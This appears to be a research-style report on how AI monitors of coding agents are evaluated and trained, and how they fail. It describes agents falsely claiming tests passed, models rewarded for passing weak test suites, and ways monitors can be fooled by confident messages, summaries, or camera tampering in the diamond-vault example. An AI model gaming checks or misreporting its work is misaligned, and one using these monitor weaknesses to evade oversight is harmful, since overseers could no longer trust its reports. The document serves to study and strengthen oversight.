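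The size of this effect may not carry over to current monitors. The named models are all more than a year old, and a limit of 40 tokens on verdict-only answers left almost no room for written reasoning. A model that reasons first might come up with the check without being told. Still, adding one sentence to a rubric takes almost no effort.

An instruction can't replace missing evidence, however. For leaks with TV at 0, Xu varied what the monitor received and whether it also had an explicit rule for comparing values:

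| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request, with different data from other customers | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

A monitor that had the rule but only one exchange was told to imagine the second run. Its imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, while a random choice among the four values would have matched 25%. The monitor usually repeated the value it had already seen. An operator would make the same mistake by telling a monitor that reads only closing messages to consider whether the log supports the claim.

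Even when the models could answer "cannot verify", they also did so in only 12.6% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient for anyone to decide. The operator therefore can't rely on the monitor to report missing evidence.

Giving a monitor the right evidence and an explicit rule does not always work. Xu repeated the test for sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. Models given a second run and a rule averaged 83.9%, but GPT-4o mini stayed at 50%, and GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. For two of seven models, the benefit in the leak test also shrank sharply as transcripts grew longer. A team has to measure the effect for its own check and model.

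Mohammadi made a similar comparison with a single 14-billion-parameter model. When the model couldn't see the agent's steps, no instruction helped it catch faults that left the reply unchanged. When it saw the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the correct runs. When it saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. A monitor may notice clear faults under any rubric, but the rubric needs to name subtler ones.

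When a rubric names one check, the monitor may skip another. The model that checked each step seldom compared the reply with the evidence. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model caught one of the four all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. In one run it went through all six steps, found them correct, and passed a reply that said the agent had cancelled a subscription, though nothing in the record mentioned one. A rubric for the test-claim monitor should therefore name both the claim in the closing message and the run in the log.

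### Judges that certified a flawed test

A team that asks a strong model whether the monitor's input can settle the disagreement cases may get a wrong answer. In an early version of the leak test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two leading language models whether anyone could detect the leaks from a single exchange. Both said the leaks were undetectable in all 40 pairs. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense. If neither value were favoured, a result that lopsided would occur about three times in 100,000.

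A monitor could therefore have beaten chance by flagging larger values, without knowing what they meant. Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's own findings. One was that models with access to the true value reached 90%. On the repaired test they reached 68.2%, because they had been relying on the size of the values.

In the repaired test, the random draw guarantees that no such cue exists. A team with hand-written cases can't get that guarantee, but it can run a few crude rules over them, such as "flag the shorter message". If one of these rules beats chance, the cases allow an easier check that the monitor could be using.

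### Shortened and summarised records

A monitor can lose evidence even when the operator believes it receives the whole session. Agent systems often show several operations as one step, pass work to other agents and return only the result, or replace older history with a summary. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how this affects verdicts. Judges were shown finished agent runs in full, with some of the detail hidden, and with that detail restored. The runs and the correct verdicts stayed the same throughout.

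Across seven models and four sets of tasks, judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when the record grouped operations into one step, 30.9% when it hid the work of other agents, and 20.3% when a marker replaced older history. Restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, while only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct became incorrect.

In a smaller experiment with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared ways of recovering lost verdicts:

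| What the judge received after losing a correct verdict | Share of verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same shortened record again | 23% to 33% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions, without their contents | 34% to 54% |
| The exact hidden record | 74% to 83% |

A list of actions is therefore a poor substitute for their results. In the running example, a log line recording that the agent ran the tests doesn't show whether the criterion was met unless it also includes the outcome.

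A judge can lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong answer or by giving none, and the difference matters to an operator. When the record grouped operations together, judges that only had to give a verdict went wrong in 15.8% of the cases they had previously judged correctly and gave no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify their evidence and decide whether it was sufficient went wrong in 10.6% of such cases and gave no verdict in 24.0%. The second kind lost more verdicts overall, but most of its losses were unanswered cases, which would alert the operator to missing evidence. The comparison is only approximate because the two kinds of judge started from different sets of correct verdicts. An operator who uses the second kind also needs someone to handle the unanswered cases.

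The monitor can also use the agent's written reasoning as evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in OpenAI's tests, monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that extra computing improved a weak monitor more when it could read the reasoning.

Whether to give the monitor the agent's reasoning depends on the criterion. The reasoning may be the best evidence of what the agent intended, but the log is enough to determine whether the tests passed after the last edit. Adding the reasoning would also give the test-claim monitor a new proxy. It could start flagging sessions in which the agent writes that it is skipping the tests, and miss those in which the agent skips them without saying so.

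### When the record is itself a proxy

A fact that a monitor can verify from a record may not be the one the operator cares about. The monitor in the running example checks that the tests passed, but the program's users need it to be correct, and some incorrect programs pass weak tests.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this problem in small language models learning to write code. The models trained on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. In some runs, a program earned a reward by passing those tests. In the others, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task from MBPP+, an extension of MBPP. In the runs that used the original tests, the main model earned rewards for 2,821 programs that failed the MBPP+ tests.

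It would be easy to count all 2,821 as incorrect programs. Instead, Zhang classified every one under written rules that a human adjudicator had approved task by task. A program might have failed the extra tests for reasons other than being wrong:

- the extra test itself rejected correct code;
- the test used an input that the task didn't allow;
- the program followed a different but reasonable convention;
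- the program ran into a time or memory limit.

After these exclusions, 1,342 programs were truly wrong, or 47.57%. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks. The figure was 68.84% under the first version of the rules and fell as the adjudicator recognised more innocent explanations. The figures for two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%, although the higher one had received the least scrutiny.

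The program was therefore not incorrect in about half of the cases where the weak and strict checks disagreed. A team that relied on the stricter tests to label such cases would have mislabelled about half of them.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that whether a check tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it actually tests and who built it. Test suites tend to accept wrong programs. Programs that check mathematical answers against an answer key are right about at least 99% of the answers they accept, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. A monitor that relied on these checks would inherit misses from test suites and false alarms from answer checkers.

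Training on the original tests also made the model look better than it was. It earned a training reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the model trained on the extra tests, but scored 0.20 points lower on new tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The weak tests did no measurable harm to the model's ability, but this was a short training run with a small model, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

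The team could have found the weak tests before training began. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of these cases, though in some of them the extra tests needed repair instead.

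## How training teaches a monitor an easier check

A monitor with a clear criterion and a complete log can apply the right check, but training can still teach it a different one. Training adjusts a model to score well on a set of labelled cases. An easier check can score better than the assigned one if reading the evidence lowers the score more than the errors it prevents would.

### When the easier check scores better

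Suppose a team trains the test-claim monitor on correctly labelled sessions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong verdict. Reading the log rather than only the closing message adds a penalty of c per session. Let d be the share of training sessions that are disagreement cases.

A monitor that applies the criterion makes no errors but pays for every log, so its average cost is c. A monitor that applies the proxy skips the log but gets every disagreement case wrong, so its average cost is d. The proxy therefore scores better whenever

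c > d

If the team trains on a normal week of sessions, d is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. The proxy wins unless reading a log costs less than one five-hundredth of an error. Now suppose the team chooses its training sessions so that half are violations, and a fifth of those still have confident messages:

d = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

Substitution has become fifty times as expensive, although the monitor and the criterion are the same as before. The team could get the same effect from a normal week's sessions by counting each miss as 50 errors. It can also go further:

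| Training sessions | Disagreement rate d |
|---|---|
| A normal week: 1% violations, a fifth of them confident | 0.2% |
| Half violations, a fifth of them confident | 10% |
| Half violations, half of them confident | 25% |
| Half violations, half of them confident, and half of the compliant sessions vague | 50% |

In the last row, vague messages are as common among compliant sessions as among violations, so the proxy does no better than chance. A monitor trained on such sessions will probably flag too many sessions in normal use, where only one in 100 is a violation. The team can correct for this by using ordinary sessions to set the cutoff.

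Collecting more sessions of the same kind doesn't help, because d is a share. A million ordinary sessions would contain 2,000 disagreement cases, and d would still be 0.2%.

Wrong labels favour the proxy. Suppose hurried reviewers give a share e of the disagreement cases the proxy's verdict. The criterion now seems to fail on those cases, so its cost rises to c + ed, while the proxy's cost falls to (1 − e)d. The proxy then scores better whenever

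c > (1 − 2e)d

If reviewers mislabel a quarter of the cases where the proxy and the assigned check disagree, reading the log needs to take only half as much effort before training favors the proxy. If they mislabel more than half, training favors the proxy even when reading the log takes no effort.

### Where the cost comes from

To reduce what a monitor costs to run, a team might deduct a little from the training reward for each token of reasoning the monitor writes. If the deduction is 0.001 per 1,000 tokens and checking a log takes 5,000 tokens, c is 0.5%. That is more than twice the disagreement rate in a normal week, but far less than the 10% rate in the set where half the cases are violations. A hard limit on computing is more serious, because if the monitor can't get through a long log within the limit, no choice of training cases will teach it to.

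A monitor that always checks the log but misreads it in one session out of 100 is right 99% of the time. The proxy is right 99.8% of the time on a normal week's sessions, so training that rewards accuracy alone would favour the proxy. On the set where half the sessions contain violations, the proxy's accuracy drops to 90% while the log reader's stays at 99%. The choice of data probably matters most early in training, when the monitor still reads logs badly.

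The proxy may also be easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect proxies to use simpler features than the intended goal, or to give the model feedback more often. In the running example, the closing message always comes at the end of the session, while the last edit and the last test run can be anywhere in the log.

The inequality is too simple in several ways. Ordinary training on labelled examples doesn't penalize the monitor for reading, and the network processes the whole log whether or not the verdict depends on it. The monitor can still end up using the proxy if it learns the proxy first. Once it does, only one session in 500 produces an error that could teach it to use the log, compared with one in ten in the set where half the sessions are violations. The disagreement rate therefore still matters, because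 it determines how strongly training corrects the proxy.

If the training data contain no cases where the assigned check and another rule give different answers, a small difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the monitor learns. If they are equally easy, the outcome can depend on chance, a problem called underspecification.

The inequality also covers only the criterion and the proxy. A monitor could combine them by flagging every vague message immediately and reading the log only when the message is confident. In the set with half violations and no vague compliant sessions, 60% of sessions have confident messages. This mixed rule makes no errors there and reduces the reading term from c to 0.6c, so it beats the criterion whenever c is above zero. In real use, it would flag every honest agent that writes a vague message after a good test run. To prevent this, the team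 has to include compliant sessions with vague messages in the training data.

Since c is hard to measure, the inequality is more useful for comparing sets of training data than for predicting what a particular monitor will learn.

### Shortcuts in pictures and games

Researchers studied this problem before there were AI agents to monitor. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned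 the positions instead of the shapes.

At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could have told stars from moons by their shape, their position or, because the moons were smaller, their number of white pixels. Which rule it learned depended partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have relied on position.

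"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a real system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. A monitor could learn something similar if one version of a coding agent produced most of the violations in its training data. It might then flag that version's style, which would work until the operator replaced the agent.

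Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts. This fits the inequality, which depends only on the share of cases where the easier check and the assigned one disagree, not on the size of the dataset.

Langosco and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and reward. They call it "goal misgeneralization" when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

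They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' ability to pursue the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents coped better with a misplaced coin when its position had varied more widely in training. An agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

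A second game gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Until the region was quite large, the agents kept using the corner as a guide even though it was no longer reliable. A little variety was enough in the first game but not in this one, and neither result establishes how many disagreement cases would be safe for a monitor.

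These experiments also show how a success rate can mislead. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way still got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could be because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident, just as the proxy monitor catches 80% of violations without checking for them.

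### When people can't label the disagreement cases

In CoinRun, the researchers could create disagreement cases by moving the coin. Researchers can't do this if nobody can tell which cases are violations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through this harder problem with an imaginary vault that uses AI to protect a diamond.

In their example, one model, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the real diamond and tampers with the picture so that the camera still shows a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the correct answers for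 simple cases they fully understand.

This training could produce two different reporters. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, so they make the same number of errors in training. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator does better because it copies the mistake. They give different answers only when tampering would fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

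A monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts can learn either to check whether the tests passed or to predict what the reviewer would say, including when the reviewer wrongly trusts a confident message.

Because d is zero by construction in the vault example, both reporters answer equally well, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that training will end with whichever has the lower penalty. They looked for training data that would separate the two reporters and for penalties that would be higher for the human simulator. For each idea, they tried to construct a situation in which it would fail.

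| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person carries out deceptive plans and labels the results | The person knows about tampering that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a very thorough observer, who would catch anything a person could plan |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that would cost too much to teach people |
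| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | They gain access to as much information as the predictor | That model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people can't use it to label anything |
| Penalise complex reporters | The human simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, but the model of human reasoning doesn't |
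| Penalise computing time | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | People's beliefs may be quick to simulate in the training cases, while a huge predictor is slow to translate |
| Penalise reliance on the predicted video, the last thing the predictor computes | The translator can answer from earlier calculations | A thief may tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal, which settles what people will believe before it settles the truth |
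| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that produces one | A human simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across similar cases | The human simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter can learn to satisfy every consistency check that people are able to apply |

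These counterexamples show that each remedy could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a remedy as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. They were more hopeful about the penalty on computing time than about the data remedies. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. They also acknowledged a more optimistic view, that reporters trained on easy questions may answer hard ones honestly.

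The test-claim monitor faces a much easier problem than the one in the vault. The log shows whether the tests passed, so a program or a careful reviewer can label any session correctly. An engineer can also write confident false claims and label them, which is the first remedy in the table. This works because a person could understand every violation. If the criterion were instead "the new code contains no flaw that a reviewer would miss", reviewers would mislabel exactly the cases that matter, and the problem would be close to the one in the vault.

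The Alignment Research Center, where the report originated, then offered prizes for new remedies. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It gave prizes to proposals that escaped all the counterexamples it had published, and then described new ones that defeated them. Some of these needed stronger assumptions about how badly things could go, so the contest did narrow the problem. Several proposals have close parallels in monitoring:

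- One was to train many reporters and keep those that agree with each other. This helps only if some of them are already direct translators, because human simulators will agree with each other too.
- Another was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, even when the camera shows the same picture. A reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.
- A third was to start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then improve both in small steps. If the predictor picks up an entirely new way of predicting, adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than extending the translator.

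EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the page of a later project on Christiano and colleagues' question, notes that people still most often find out what information a model contains by asking it in some way. Operators do this when they ask a monitor to explain its verdicts, and a human simulator would give explanations that a person finds convincing.

### Surface cues in reward models

Recent experiments show that the way a model computes its score can affect which rule it learns, even when the training data are identical. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small final layer to a language model and calculates the score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score measures how much more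 probable training has made the answer:

score = β × ln (probability of the answer now ÷ probability before training)

where β is a fixed scaling factor.

In one experiment, the prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds learned to rank every original pair correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

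Razin and colleagues traced this to the effect of a single training step, which raises the score of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In an explicit model, the effect on a third answer depends on whether its internal representation is closer to the preferred answer's or the rejected one's. Those representations capture some of the meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer tends to gain as well. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on which tokens the answers share, so raising the preferred answer's score can lower the score of a paraphrase that uses different tokens. The mathematical analysis assumes that training leaves the internal representations unchanged, but the prediction also held in experiments where they could change.

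The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that involves finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. The implicit models told valid trips from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a valid trip.

The difference was smaller and less one-sided on realistic data. The researchers trained six language models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on a public collection of rated chatbot answers:

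| Test data | Accuracy of explicit models | Accuracy of implicit models |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Answers about mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on the unfamiliar subjects, so a team that tested only on those subjects would have chosen the kind that relies more on wording. The explicit models also relied on wording, since rewording the answers lowered their scores by almost nine points.

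For a monitor, it is safer to calculate the score from a representation of the whole session. Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict and using the probability of "yes" as the score also seems to work, since Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit models hold for this method. But neither method ensures that the monitor reads the log. A model could recognise vagueness in any wording and still apply the proxy, and some trained verifiers have accepted answers with no content.

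### Surface cues in monitors

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested monitors on 1,000 short sequences of actions, in matched ethical and unethical versions. The monitor received only the steps before the first openly unethical one and had to predict whether the sequence would end badly. In one example, a university publishes its admission criteria, changes their weights and discusses how well applicants fit with particular staff. Each step is legitimate, but together they make it easier to favour certain candidates.

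The benchmark measures performance by F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. Half of the sequences are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667. People averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4, the most advanced model they could access, scored 0.815, and newer models may do better. Three Qwen3Guard models, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically to detect unsafe content, scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

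The researchers conclude that training on open misconduct doesn't prepare a monitor to recognise the steps leading up to it. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the guard models learned a proxy. A guard model that correctly checks whether the text it is given is unsafe would also pass these early steps, because nothing unsafe has happened yet.

General-purpose models also did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on superficial cues. But innocent-looking steps contain less evidence, so a monitor that weighed the whole sequence correctly would probably do worse on them too. The models' written reasoning gives the researchers' interpretation some further support, since in most of the Qwen3 models' misses, the model had either trusted a formal procedure or judged each step separately. But another language model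 classified these explanations, and written reasons may not show what a verdict depended on. Most of the monitors were ready-made models, so the results also can't show whether their training caused the problem.

The researchers generated the benchmark's sequences with a language model. Its first drafts of the unethical sequences contained phrases such as "frame as" that hinted at the hidden purpose, so the researchers replaced them with neutral wording. A team that writes its own confident false claims for training can leave similar traces. For example, if one engineer with a distinctive style writes all of them, the monitor could learn to recognise that style instead of checking the log. The same can happen when a team adds a batch of new examples to retrain a monitor after a failure. Writing the compliant sessions in the same way as the violations removes this cue, because the style then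 appears equally often in both groups.

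## Testing what the verdict depends on before the monitor goes into use

Before a trained monitor goes into use, the team can test whether its verdicts depend on the log or on the closing message. Cases where the two conflict are rare in ordinary traffic, so the team has to create them.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that are alike except for one fact or feature. The verdict should change with the fact but not with the appearance. For the test-claim monitor, the team could proceed like this:

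1. Take a real session in which the tests passed after the last edit and the closing message says "All 36 tests pass".
2. Change the fact by moving the last edit to just after the last passing run. The log has the same length and the same commands as before, but the claim is now false, so the monitor should flag it.
3. Go back to the original session and change the appearance, by replacing the message with "all tests passing now, I think". The claim is still true, so the monitor should pass it.
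4. Make both changes to the same session, which gives a false claim in a vague message.
5. Check every version. A program can confirm the order of edits and runs, but a person should confirm that the vague message still claims the tests passed.

The change also has to be visible in what the monitor receives, since no monitor can separate two identical inputs.

The last step matters because edits often change more than the writer intended. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims, using a language model to write longer versions that were supposed to mean the same. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't fix this, but a program that rejected versions containing any of a list of such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

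The team should report both results for the same monitor, because a monitor that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score when only the appearance changes, and one that changes its verdict after any edit gets a perfect score when the fact changes.

Asking for a score instead of a yes or no also helps, because testers can then set each judge's cutoff to meet a common standard of stability. Without that standard, a judge can seem more responsive to the facts only because its verdicts are less stable. Chen and colleagues set each cutoff so that at least 90% of the judge's verdicts held under harmless edits. At those cutoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict for 56.1% of the edits that should have changed it, and Llama 4 Scout for 9.3%.

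### A two-by-two test

Suppose the team makes all four versions of 50 sessions, which gives 50 sessions in each cell of a two-by-two table. The monitor judges every session twice and contradicts itself on only one, a false claim with a vague message. It flags these shares:

| | Confident message | Vague message | Effect of a vague message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run after the last edit | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
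| Tests not run after the last edit | 30% | 95% | 65 points |
| Effect of not running the tests | 28 points | 55 points | |

A monitor that applied the criterion would flag nothing in the first row and everything in the second. For this monitor, the average effects are:

effect of the fact = ½ (28 + 55) = 41.5 points

effect of the message = ½ (38 + 65) = 51.5 points

The monitor uses the log, but in this sample it relies more on the message. This would be hard to see from its ordinary results. In a normal week, it would catch 76 of the 80 violations with vague messages and 6 of the 20 with confident ones. That total of 82 out of 100 is close to the 80 that a careless monitor catches by reading the log.

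With 50 sessions in a cell, each average effect has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so both effects are clearly real. The difference between them is much less certain. When the team subtracts one from the other, two of the four cells cancel out:

51.5 − 41.5 = 40 − 30 = 10 points

The comparison therefore depends entirely on the disagreement cases, which are true claims in vague messages and false claims in confident ones. Treating the sessions as independent, its margin of error is

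1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.19

The difference could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to 29 points, so the test can't establish that the message matters more. Judging each session twice doesn't help much, because the second verdict nearly always repeats the first.

A paired comparison could be more precise because the four versions come from the same sessions, but it wouldn't settle the question here. In the most favourable case, all 15 sessions flagged for a confident false claim would be among the 20 flagged for a vague true one. Only five sessions would then differ, all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce that result one time in 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the team would need about 350 independent sessions for each of these two versions.

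The team can still decide whether to use the monitor without knowing which effect is larger. The message should have no effect, but its effect is probably between 42 and 61 points. Fifty sessions in each cell are plenty to show that this monitor isn't ready.

### Discrimination and the cutoff

A flag rate can change because the monitor has become worse at telling violations from compliant cases, or because its threshold for flagging has changed. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates these two explanations.

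The simplest version assumes that each case produces some amount of suspicion. The amounts for compliant cases and for violations form two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor flags whatever lies above its cutoff. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them is c (many papers call this the "criterion"). The formulas are:

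d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is about 1.96. A positive c means that the monitor is reluctant to flag. The two-by-two test gives:

| Closing message | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30% | 2% | −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53 | 1.29 |
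| Vague | 95% | 40% | 1.65 + 0.25 = 1.90 | −0.70 |

The two values of d′ are within sampling error of each other, partly because the 2% rate comes from a single session. The monitor therefore seems to use the log about equally well with either message. But the cutoff differs by two standard deviations, so the monitor needs far less evidence to flag a session with a vague message. A monitor that relied only on the message would have a d′ of 0 in both rows.

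The team needs to remove the message's influence on the verdict, because lowering the cutoff for all sessions would cause too many false alarms. To catch 95% of the confident false claims without getting better at telling true claims from false ones, the monitor would have to flag about 55% of the confident true claims and 97% of the vague true ones.

Two models can have similar combined scores but different cutoffs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that decide when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi often calls it when it shouldn't. They therefore need opposite corrections, even though they discriminate about equally well.

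In practice, the same change can affect both d′ and c. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. But Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, affected both. The value of c also depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a team should compare monitors on the same cases with the same prompt and settings.

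### When a thorough account raises suspicion

In the running example, a vague message makes the monitor more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as monitors and found that a detailed account of careful work can have the same effect. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant had to recommend a restaurant that met every requirement in a request. The recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement. When it broke one, a customer review in the evidence always revealed the violation.

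The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of how it had checked them. The account could be missing, a short summary, or a walkthrough of each requirement. A fourth version of the account added an explicit claim to have verified the requirement in question, which was false when the recommendation was wrong. Across 4,551 verdicts, the monitors caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with every kind of account. What changed was how often they rejected correct ones. These are the results when the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described:

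| Assistant's account | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with a claim of verification | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The monitors became more likely to reject recommendations, which lowered accuracy by ten points, but they were no worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Catch rates were so close to 100% that d′, the measure of this ability, depends on a few misses and is imprecise, though the rise in false alarms is clear without it.

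Chen, Zheng and colleagues also ran the test with each review labelled by restaurant. This reduced false alarms, but they still increased with more detailed accounts in three of the five models. To find out why, two language models independently sorted the stated reasons for all 934 wrong rejections:

| Stated reason for rejecting a correct recommendation | Unlabelled reviews (592 rejections) | Labelled reviews (342 rejections) |
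|---|---|---|
| The monitor can't tell which restaurant a review describes | 60% to 61% | 0% |
| No review confirms that a requirement is met | 10% to 11% | 48% to 52% |
| The monitor cites evidence against the recommendation | 29% | 46% to 48% |
| Other | 0% to 1% | 2% to 4% |

In the second row, the monitors treated "not proven" as "wrong". By one classifier's count, even with labelled reviews, the model qwen3-next-80b gave this kind of reason three times when there was no account and 15 times when the account claimed verification. Two Claude Opus models showed no such increase.

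The two classifiers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, and agreed reasonably well with two people who labelled 103 of the reasons. But the stated reasons don't reliably show what caused each rejection. Going by the percentages, rejections for lack of proof rose from roughly 60 to roughly 170 once the reviews had labels. Some monitors may have given a different reason for a rejection they would have made anyway.

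Confidence scores wouldn't have helped detect the worst case. Qwen3-next-80b's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

A rubric should specify what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. For the test-claim monitor, a complete log with no passing run after the last edit proves a violation, but a log with a missing section may not. The rubric should treat these two cases differently.

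### When the monitor relies on an incomplete record

If an operator adds a summary line with the times of the last edit and the last passing run, the monitor may rely on that line instead of the log. This becomes a problem if the program that writes the line sometimes makes mistakes.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* Judges had to decide whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that was still in force on a given date. The test used 48 cases in which a newer standard had replaced an older one. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements.

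For every wrong answer, the researchers wrote matched answers that were correct, to expose judges that used a shortcut:

| What the answer cites | Correct? | Rule that would give the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The old document, after its replacement | No | Pass everything |
| The new document | Yes | Flag everything |
| The old document, on a date before its replacement | Yes | Flag old documents |
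| An old document that a newer one updated without replacing | Yes | Flag any document that has a newer relative |

A pilot showed why these controls were necessary. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 wrong answers, but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the old document before it was replaced. Its catch rate was similar to those of the leading models, even though it was ignoring the dates.

Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge's output stated that the document had been replaced. The reason also matters when counting false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, but none of its objections was that the document was out of date.

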